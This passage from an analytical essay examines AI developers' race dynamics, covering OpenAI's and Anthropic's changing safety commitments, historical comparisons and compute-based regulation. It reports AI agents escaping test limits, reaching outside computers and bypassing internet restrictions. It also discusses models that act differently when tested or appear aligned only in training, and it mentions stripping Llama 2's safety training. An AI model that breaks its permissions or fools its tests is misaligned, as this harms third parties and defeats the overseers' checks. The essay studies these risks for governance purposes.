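In their email to Musk, they admitted that during the negotiations they had let the idea of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't objected to his control sooner. That admission deserves more attention than the sums. If they were right about themselves, within about two months the prospect of equity had distracted two committed people from the question they considered most important, before any outside investor had bought a share.

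Personal gain and the need for compute were both reasons to choose the same kind of company, so we can't tell from the choice alone which mattered more. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about another note from 2017, in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that his stake was by then worth almost $30 billion.

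Both sides also chose their exhibits to win a case. *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces a ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Brockman's notes could be read as a sign that he meant to deceive Musk about keeping the nonprofit. OpenAI denies that anyone lied to Musk. The court never settled the dispute, because in May 2026 an advisory jury took only two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict also left open whether the founders had created a charitable trust and then violated it, which Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) lists among the questions before the court.

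### A company with a limit on profits

In January 2018 Brockman was still urging his colleagues to try their best to remain a nonprofit, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." They set up a company just over a year later.

OpenAI (2019) wrote in *OpenAI LP* that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Its new "capped-profit" structure limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit.

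The founders tried hard to raise money from investors without having to take orders from them. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed a document accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment.

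OpenAI also said in 2019 that it would focus exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. By 2025, if the leaked accounts are right, it was taking in $13 billion a year from customers.

The cost of compute is probably the best explanation for this reversal. STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), a recorded Stanford talk, says that large neural networks need compute, "end of story", and that this is why OpenAI couldn't simply stay a nonprofit. The AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) describes a business put together in haste to exploit the popularity of OpenAI's products, pay for computing and satisfy a growing list of investors. But AI Now also argues that the idea of AGI is itself a tool for attracting investment, customers and staff. On that account, the company's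 ambitions were at least as important in raising the money as the technology's need for it. AI Now also suspects that the founders had profit in mind all along.

### Removing the limit

The cap lasted about six years. Investors in two later funding rounds reportedly got the right to reclaim their money if the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI after certain deadlines. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, an online analysis, puts the total at $26.6 billion plus interest.

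In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still dropped the profit cap. Altman's reason was that OpenAI now had serious rivals. He wrote at the time that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate.

OpenAI has had its new structure since 28 October 2025. According to its *Our structure*, the company is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business legally required to advance a stated mission and consider everyone it affects. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI says the foundation still controls the company, and in January 2026 it valued the foundation's shares in the company at about $130 billion.

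The cap may not have cost anyone anything yet. Microsoft had put in $13 billion, and *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* values its stake at $135 billion, a little over ten times as much. A cap of 100 times the investment would have left room for almost another tenfold gain, although OpenAI had warned that later investors would get lower caps. The cap mattered more for money that OpenAI hadn't raised yet. The same article reports annual revenue of over $13 billion and plans to spend an estimated $1 trillion on computing infrastructure, and concludes that OpenAI needed further funding and would now be under more pressure to become profitable.

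Critics saw OpenAI's restructuring as a betrayal of its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes OpenAI's founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development, which makes it odd for OpenAI to start developing AGI for profit.

OpenAI most likely tried to end the nonprofit's control because of its investors and stopped trying because of state officials. It was building AI with deep learning the whole time, so the officials changed the outcome without changing the technique. The published documents don't include the investors' contracts or show whether the foundation's directors have ever used their control to slow anything down.

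### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions.

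In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that kept this promise would have zero enmity towards a careful rival, and enmity is half of what makes their race dangerous. But the promise had a major weakness, because OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone wouldn't be enough, and that commitment would make it hard for the company to recognise when to step aside.

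For several years OpenAI pointed to this clause as a safeguard. In 2019 it said it was willing to merge with another organisation even if its investors got nothing. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) listed the clause and the cap on returns among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company but did not repeat the promise to stop and assist.

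Euronews concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't strictly withdraw it. Altman does say he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement is much vaguer than the Charter, since it has no trigger and commits OpenAI to nothing in particular. He also promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but doesn't explain this change.

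Competition is the most likely reason. In 2018 people could imagine one careful project nearing the goal well ahead of everyone else. By 2026 several companies were overtaking each other every few weeks, and it would have been hard to say which one to assist. Investors may also have mattered. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and few people would buy shares in a company that had promised to help a competitor win.

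Altman gives a different reason for OpenAI's spending. He writes that the company buys huge amounts of compute ahead of its revenue because it believes in universal prosperity and wants to put capable AI in everyone's hands. A company that wanted only to beat its rivals would buy the same chips, so the purchases can't confirm or refute his account.

### A fifth of the compute for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date. Gan notes that this share was to be spread over four years and did not include any compute OpenAI secured later.

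The difference is large for a company that grows this fast. Suppose OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its 2023 chips for the team for all of the four years, while its total computing power grew fourfold a year, roughly its recent rate. The team's share would have been 20 percent at the start, 5 percent after one year, 1.25 percent after two and 0.3 percent after three. OpenAI could have kept the literal terms of its promise while safety research became a tiny share of its work.

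OpenAI seems not to have kept the pledge even in that form. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it the promised fifth.

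The shortage of compute clearly contributed to this episode, but it can't explain why safety researchers in particular didn't get enough. Leike blamed products, but research and development accounted for most of OpenAI's compute spending that year, so the alignment team was probably competing for chips mainly with colleagues building the next models. Someone at OpenAI chose between them, most plausibly because of rivals' progress. The company hasn't published how it divided its chips, and we don't know whether the team could have used a full fifth.

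A pledge like this would also have been hard for outsiders to check. Gan points out that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but have much more trouble telling safety research from capability research. Even a generous pledge would not end a race. In Gan's model of three racing companies, forcing each to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

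### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a stronger promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safety measures each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet those requirements. A rival's progress would not ordinarily excuse it from doing so.

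The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stricter limits on help with weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which the policy required them. These measures cost money and annoyed some customers.

But Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state getting close to causing a catastrophe. A version from October 2024 went further, allowing that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

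Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the earlier exception the general rule. Anthropic would now pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

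Semafor headlined its story *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called its own *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). As both outlets point out, a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest for a company without a lead.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, though. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, so someone who thinks Anthropic does better safety research than its rivals could reasonably want it to stay near the front. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody ever pauses.

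The new condition closely resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic probably didn't base the condition on the model. The median lead on Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so the promise will hardly ever apply unless Anthropic counts a lead that short as significant.

This is the clearest case of rivals changing a developer's stated policy, because the policy itself refers to rivals. Compute costs could have contributed indirectly, through the minimum payments Anthropic owes its suppliers, but the policy doesn't mention those payments. We also can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise if it had ever had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

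### The pauses of 2026

Six months later both companies paused some of their work anyway.

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of the limits set for them in tests and reached other organisations' computers. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

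OpenAI went further in September, after another agent bypassed the restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with software tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

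OpenAI gave up a flagship product while it was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic acted after dropping its formal commitment to pause, and without the lead its new policy seemed to require. These decisions don't fit a simple version of the pessimists' argument, in which companies can't stop because they have borrowed against future sales and are only weeks apart.

The pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, however, because a company that cared only about its profits might have paused too. An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry customers and investigations, and by September OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry. Unlike the shared catastrophe in the race models, much of the harm in these incidents fell on the company that caused it. Government pressure and fear of liability explain the pauses at least as well as concern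 about catastrophe does.

They were also short. Two weeks is less than a third of the median lead, and OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it let the large training run go ahead. Giving up GPT-6.1 Astra was a much bigger sacrifice and counts for more.

By November, Epoch AI ranked a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as one of the two most capable models. So the September pause delayed OpenAI's next flagship model by a couple of months at most. The company may have fixed the problem quickly, or it may have lowered its standard for being confident. OpenAI had set no measurable standard for resuming, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise. They could have if OpenAI had committed earlier to specific tests and to having an outside body confirm the results.

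### Calls for a slower pace, and the Accord

Between OpenAI's pauses, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

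According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies accepted the step that would slow them little, but neither promised to slow down unless others did too. This extends the reasoning of Anthropic's revised policy to the whole industry.

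Some critics suspect a different motive. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. A company with a million chips has an obvious interest in rules that keep newcomers out. One way to judge the leaders' sincerity is by the rules they support. A ceiling on their own capability research would hold them back, while a licence that only large companies can afford would mainly hurt their competitors. The essay and the letter show what people were willing to say in public, and some of the letter's signatories may have put their careers at risk by signing. But neither document shows how hard any of them pressed for slower work inside their companies.

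The first agreement to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. But as Gan points out, it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

Four of those companies' leaders or senior executives had endorsed a slower pace that month, so the omission needs explaining. The most likely reason is government pressure. President Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and a government that doesn't want AI to slow down is unlikely to host an agreement to slow it. Nvidia also had its own reason to leave speed out, because it earns its money from the growth in compute. The text doesn't show who asked for what, or whether any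 company offered a limit that another refused.

Amodei's essay depended on coordination, but by November there was still none that could restrain a company. At that point Gan still described the voluntary Accord as the industry's latest response. The audits could still make AI safer at whatever speed the companies choose, but each signatory remains free to set its speed based on what the others do.

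## Comparisons with other technologies and other institutions

OpenAI and Anthropic both use deep learning under weak regulation, so their records can't show whether the technology or the weak regulation does more of the damage. Other cases differ in one or the other. In the 1980s, governments competed over AI built from logic and hand-written rules. In 2022, a research consortium trained a large neural network on a public supercomputer, with no product to sell. Drug companies spend heavily to beat their rivals but can't sell a medicine until a regulator approves it.

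### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of axioms and the computer runs it by proving statements from them. For example, the computer can prove that Ann is Cara's grandparent from the axioms that Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Cara's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent. The project aimed for 100 million to a billion such inferences a second, when a typical workstation performed about 100,000.

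DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with its own plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983). It proposed spending $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and about $600 million in total over five years. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group. All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists.

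Faults in hand-written rules are easier to correct because people can read the rules. DARPA's plan describes a conventionally programmed radar that was tracking four approaching aircraft when they suddenly flew off in different directions. The radar followed the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Within days, engineers worked out the cause, wrote new software at home and had it flown to the front. DARPA told the story to show that such programs were too rigid for war, but the engineers could fix this one by finding and rewriting the faulty code, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

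Fear of falling behind did a lot to sell the American programme. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, the head of DARPA's computing office, Robert Kahn, justified the spending in September 1982 by competition with Japan. He said Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on the relevant technology, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field." By May 1983 his proposal named the Soviet Union as the threat instead, though it still covered the same three areas of research (microelectronics, computer design and AI). Apart from foreign competition, Kahn also wanted the spending because he thought budget cuts in the 1970s had left American universities with more talent than they had money to use.

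The popular press was less restrained. Creative Computing (1984), a magazine for computer enthusiasts, said Japan was planning to package and sell knowledge, which it called "the miracle product", as other countries sell energy or food.

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project cost a little under ¥57 billion in total, or about $320 million. IBM alone had spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982. The United States feared being outspent, but it put an extra $1 billion into Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, about three times what Japan spent on its project.

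### Whether it was a race

The contest had few of the features that make a race dangerous. American officials believed that whoever came first would dominate the computer industry, but Japan intended to make its results available to other countries and had invited Britain to join. A country that came second would probably have lost some sales without being shut out.

Developers also had little caution to give up for speed. A research group that hurried its expert system got a worse one, and the people who suffered were mostly its own programmers. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, feared that DARPA's programme would produce autonomous weapons, and DARPA's own plan predicted that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. If DARPA had got such a system working and the armed forces had installed it early to stay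 ahead of the Soviet Union, both conditions for a race would have been met. But as Roland and Shiman note, the programme never built the weapons its critics feared.

### Compute that bought too little

Like deep learning, rule-based AI needed a lot of compute. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, computing power was the key limit on AI progress when the American programme began. Much of the Japanese project consisted of designing faster hardware. The planners of DARPA's vehicle thought its vision system alone would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while computers at the time could execute 30 million to 40 million.

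Strategic Computing differed from deep learning in how little its AI research gained from faster hardware. The program did produce much faster machines, some with large numbers of processors working in parallel, but its AI researchers couldn't turn that speed into general intelligence. They never managed to combine the parts of an expert system, such as chains of logic and reasoning under uncertainty, into one program that would work for any subject, and the central goal stayed about as far away as before despite the money and hardware.

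Nobody could forecast the returns, either, because the program had nothing like a scaling law. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted dated milestones that he could show to Congress. Kahn thought this was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. The final plan included timelines anyway, based on experts' guesses about where their fields might be in five or ten years. Vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, were disappointing, while speech recognition met or beat its targets.

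Japan's project built five parallel computers for logic programming, but cheaper general-purpose machines soon outperformed them and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. In the United States, DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The navy got two useful planning programs, and the use of a logistics program in the 1991 Gulf War is said to have repaid all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. By the early 1990s the American programme had dropped its goal of machine intelligence and was focused on building fast computers. Japan never took the lead, and Roland and Shiman report that America's advantage in AI and software grew over the decade, though they give Strategic Computing only part of the credit.

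I think the way this contest ended is the best evidence for the pessimists in this history. No treaty or regulator stopped it. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut funding for expert systems because he saw little promise in them. Funders will eventually abandon a technique if spending more on it stops producing better results, however much they fear a rival, but spending more on deep learning has so far kept producing them.

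Technique isn't the only difference in this comparison, though. Governments paid for the earlier work, few of the researchers had customers waiting, and the sums were small. Anthropic spent nearly nine times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as Strategic Computing's extra billion dollars, before adjusting for inflation. The earlier technique wasn't uniform either, because the successful speech systems relied heavily on statistics from recorded speech. And expert systems weren't the theory of intelligence that the pessimists miss, since a program can copy a doctor's rules without explaining how a doctor thinks.

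The bigger difficulty is that the technology failed. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. If so, neither country had a dangerous system to release too early. We can't tell from the 1980s how careful two rivals would have been if AI built from rules or theory had worked.

### A public laboratory for deep learning

BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, used the same technique as the companies' models, but more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries built it in a project called BigScience. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and French public research bodies gave it computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. The training run took 117 days on 384 chips.

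BLOOM had 176 billion weights, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, the model OpenAI had announced two years earlier. It learned from about 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so the usual approximation gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.76 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.66 \times 10^{11}) = 3.9 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. That is two thirds of what DeepMind had used for Gopher and about 15 percent of what Google used for PaLM, its largest language model of spring 2022. On broad English-language tests, BLOOM came well behind the best closed models.

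Money explains only part of the gap. Eighteen days after BLOOM's training began, DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, which implied that developers should train on about 20 tokens per weight. BLOOM was trained on about two. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of roughly 57 billion weights on more than a trillion tokens. A company with spare chips could have started again, but BigScience had a fixed grant of computer time and finished the run it had planned.

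The consortium behaved in several ways as critics of the companies would like. Its members spent about a year on the project, argued over which data they had a right to use, wrote an ethical charter, and published the code and training records along with the weights. The licence banned a list of harmful uses, but it relied on users to obey it, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

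The BigScience consortium released BLOOM within a week of finishing the training run. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the following month and spent about seven months on testing and further training before releasing it. By that measure, OpenAI was more cautious, even though it was competing for the lead. The comparison is a bit unfair to BigScience, since GPT-4 was far more capable and there was more to test for. Still, it suggests that a public project's openness and its caution before release need separate measures.

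BLOOM's development may have been calmer because of its institutions or because the consortium wasn't trying to win. No one in the consortium stood to lose a market if a rival's model came out first, and a three-month delay would mainly have disappointed the participants. The project was both publicly funded and away from the frontier, so this case alone can't separate the two explanations.

In May 2022 Meta, a profit-seeking company, published OPT-175B, its imitation of GPT-3. It gave researchers the weights on request and released its engineers' logbook, which recorded crashes and restarts. Like the consortium, Meta wasn't trying to take the lead with its model, and it was nearly as open. OpenAI, by contrast, changed from a nonprofit to a company with investors and products once it had decided to keep up with Google. The three cases suggest that wanting to lead matters more than who owns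 the laboratory, but they are very few and differ in many other respects.

A public laboratory at the frontier would be a much better test, but nobody has built one. It would need billions of dollars rather than €3 million, and the governments funding it would probably expect something in return. Strategic Computing had no shareholders, yet its managers still promoted it to Congress as a way of staying ahead of a foreign rival. Public ownership might remove the pressure to make sales without reducing the pressure to lead, particularly if two governments each had such a laboratory.

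### Approval before sale

Drug development is closer to the AI companies' situation, because the developers are private, the costs are high and being early is worth a great deal. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated that bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, including spending on failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Without that return, the figure was about $1.4 billion. The data came from drug companies and weren't public. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used published accounts and put the median at roughly $1 billion. Clinical trials and approval take about eight years on average, and only about one in eight drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

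Capital is at least as much of a barrier in drug development as in AI, and every month of testing leaves a company less time to sell its drug under patent. Yet companies can't gain by skipping the required trials, and one that conceals a danger may later face costly lawsuits. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks, and three years later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

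American drug companies didn't always have to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1937 one company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The authorities could act only because the company had mislabeled the product as an elixir, a name reserved for mixtures containing alcohol. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Drug chemistry hadn't changed in the meantime, so this is a fairly clear case of new rules changing how developers behave.

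The pandemic offers another comparison, because every government was desperate to have a vaccine early. On 11 August 2020 Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine after trials in only 76 people. AstraZeneca's vaccine also uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, but Britain didn't authorise it until the end of December, after trials in many thousands of people. The Russian vaccine later appeared to work well, but officials could not have known that when they approved it.

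Western companies developed Covid-19 vaccines extremely fast without skipping the large trials. They overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. US law largely protected the makers from lawsuits over these vaccines, which suggests that they ran the trials mainly because they needed approval. This is some evidence against the claim that capital drives carelessness. Strict rules kept the companies from dropping tests, so they used capital to speed up development in other ways.

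When drug approval is strict, patients can die waiting for a drug that turns out to work. Strict approval also came after disasters that society could survive and learn from, which pessimists doubt will be possible with advanced AI.

### What a licence would have to test

*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering a system similar to drug regulation for the most capable AI models, and lists several preparatory steps governments should take first. The obvious objection is that drug trials test for a known kind of harm in a known kind of patient, while there is no agreed test for whether an AI system is dangerous.

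The fact that nobody understands what goes on inside a neural network can't be the whole explanation for this. American regulators approved lithium for treating mania in 1970 without knowing how it worked, and doctors still argue about how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness. By May 2024 the same regulators had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning, according to *Certified Safe*. A program that looks for tumours in scans can be easy to check against scans whose answers are known, even if nobody understands how it works.

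Trials can make up for missing theory because of a simple piece of statistics. If a drug causes a serious reaction in a share $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing none in a trial of $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

for large $n$. After 3,000 patients without a serious reaction, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The same sum works for a chatbot. Three million test conversations without a serious failure would put the rate below one in a million, which could still mean up to 100 failures a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations.

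The calculation assumes that the test cases are like the real ones. For drugs this is roughly true, since human bodies are alike in most of the ways that matter and a pill doesn't act differently because it is in a trial. The assumption fails for a general-purpose AI agent, because its users will give it tasks and tools that no tester thought of, and it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists among the risks a system that appears aligned during training but shows other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. No number of ordinary tests would rule this out, which is the problem Soares illustrated with Bob, the mock-dictator.

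Researchers don't even agree on which harms from AI to look for. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into any one category of cause. Drug regulators have been surprised too, most famously by the birth defects that thalidomide caused, but they could then add birth defects to the list of harms they test for.

A licensing system that relies on a weak test can look strict but achieve little. Suppose ten of every 100 new models are dangerous and the test wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones.

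| Share of dangerous models the test catches (%) | Dangerous models among those licensed (%) |
|---|---|
| 90 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10 |

In the last row, the test is as likely to fail a safe model as a dangerous one. Developers still have to wait for a licence, but the licensed models are just as dangerous as the unlicensed ones would have been. Soares expects regulators to end up in this situation, as he argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Companies would also learn what it takes to pass the test and train their models to do it, which a drug company can't do with a pill.

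Timing also makes AI harder to license than medicine. A new medicine can't hurt patients until someone gives it to them, so regulators can step in before then, and American companies need permission even for the first trial in humans. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during testing, before the companies had put anything up for approval or sale. A licence for AI would therefore also have to cover training and internal use, when there may be no finished model to examine.

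Deep learning is therefore still partly to blame. Strict rules can make rivals careful even when development is very expensive, as in the drug industry, but those rules depend on tests that people trust, and such tests are hard to design for deep learning systems. The systems' generality adds to the difficulty as much as their opacity does. A regulator could already license a neural network for reading medical scans, but would struggle with any system that could take on almost any job a person can do at a computer, even one built from a theory. A theory would help predict what such a system does in untested situations. Until one exists, officials can still limit the compute used to train a system or the tools it may control.

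## Whether dependence on compute makes a race easier to stop

Deep learning uses so much hardware that officials can limit the compute that goes into a model by counting chips and hours, without having to judge whether the model is safe. This is probably the best objection to the pessimists' case. A government can find a data centre that draws as much power as a town, but it would have had little chance of finding the small team with a secret theory that pessimists once expected to build superintelligence.

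### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute a good target for regulators. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

Outsiders can detect large amounts of compute. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in a building that satellites can photograph. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, because anyone who reads a published method can copy it with little effort. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

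Compute is quantifiable too, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
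|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are Sastry and colleagues' own judgements. The last column may explain why they want regulators to act before training ends. A finished model is a file that thieves can steal, run on a few chips and easily change. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for $200, using a single graphics chip.

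Controls on AI chips could leave ordinary computers unaffected, because data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. But an inspector who finds a data centre can't tell from that alone what its chips are doing, and a determined government could put one underground. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss a register of AI chips and reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. They also describe, as highly speculative ideas, chips that would stop working when a digital licence expired or that could connect only to a fixed number of others.

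### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use compute to decide which developers to watch. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. This threshold is about half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4's training used.

Developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting this test, or of learning that it will. They can often know early because they have to set compute aside before training starts, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Another recital, on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training compute as only one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. That recital also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating training data, which closes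 a loophole.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). When a company distils or compresses a large model, the compute used to train the original still counts towards whether the smaller version is a general-purpose model.

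California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. A model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but set a lower one of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Narrow models can be dangerous with far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people do, took less than $10^{23}$ operations to train.

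All these thresholds decide who has to report, test or plan. None of them stops a developer from training a larger model.

### The pessimists' own proposal

MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares, would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

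The ban would have prevented the training of many existing models, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The public consortium behind BLOOM would have needed approval to train its model. Companies could keep running existing models for their customers.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and put inspectors in data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at 30 percent of their top speed perform about $4.8 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. They would take 24 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost seven years to reach the banned level. A hidden cluster of the permitted size is therefore a minor threat with today's methods.

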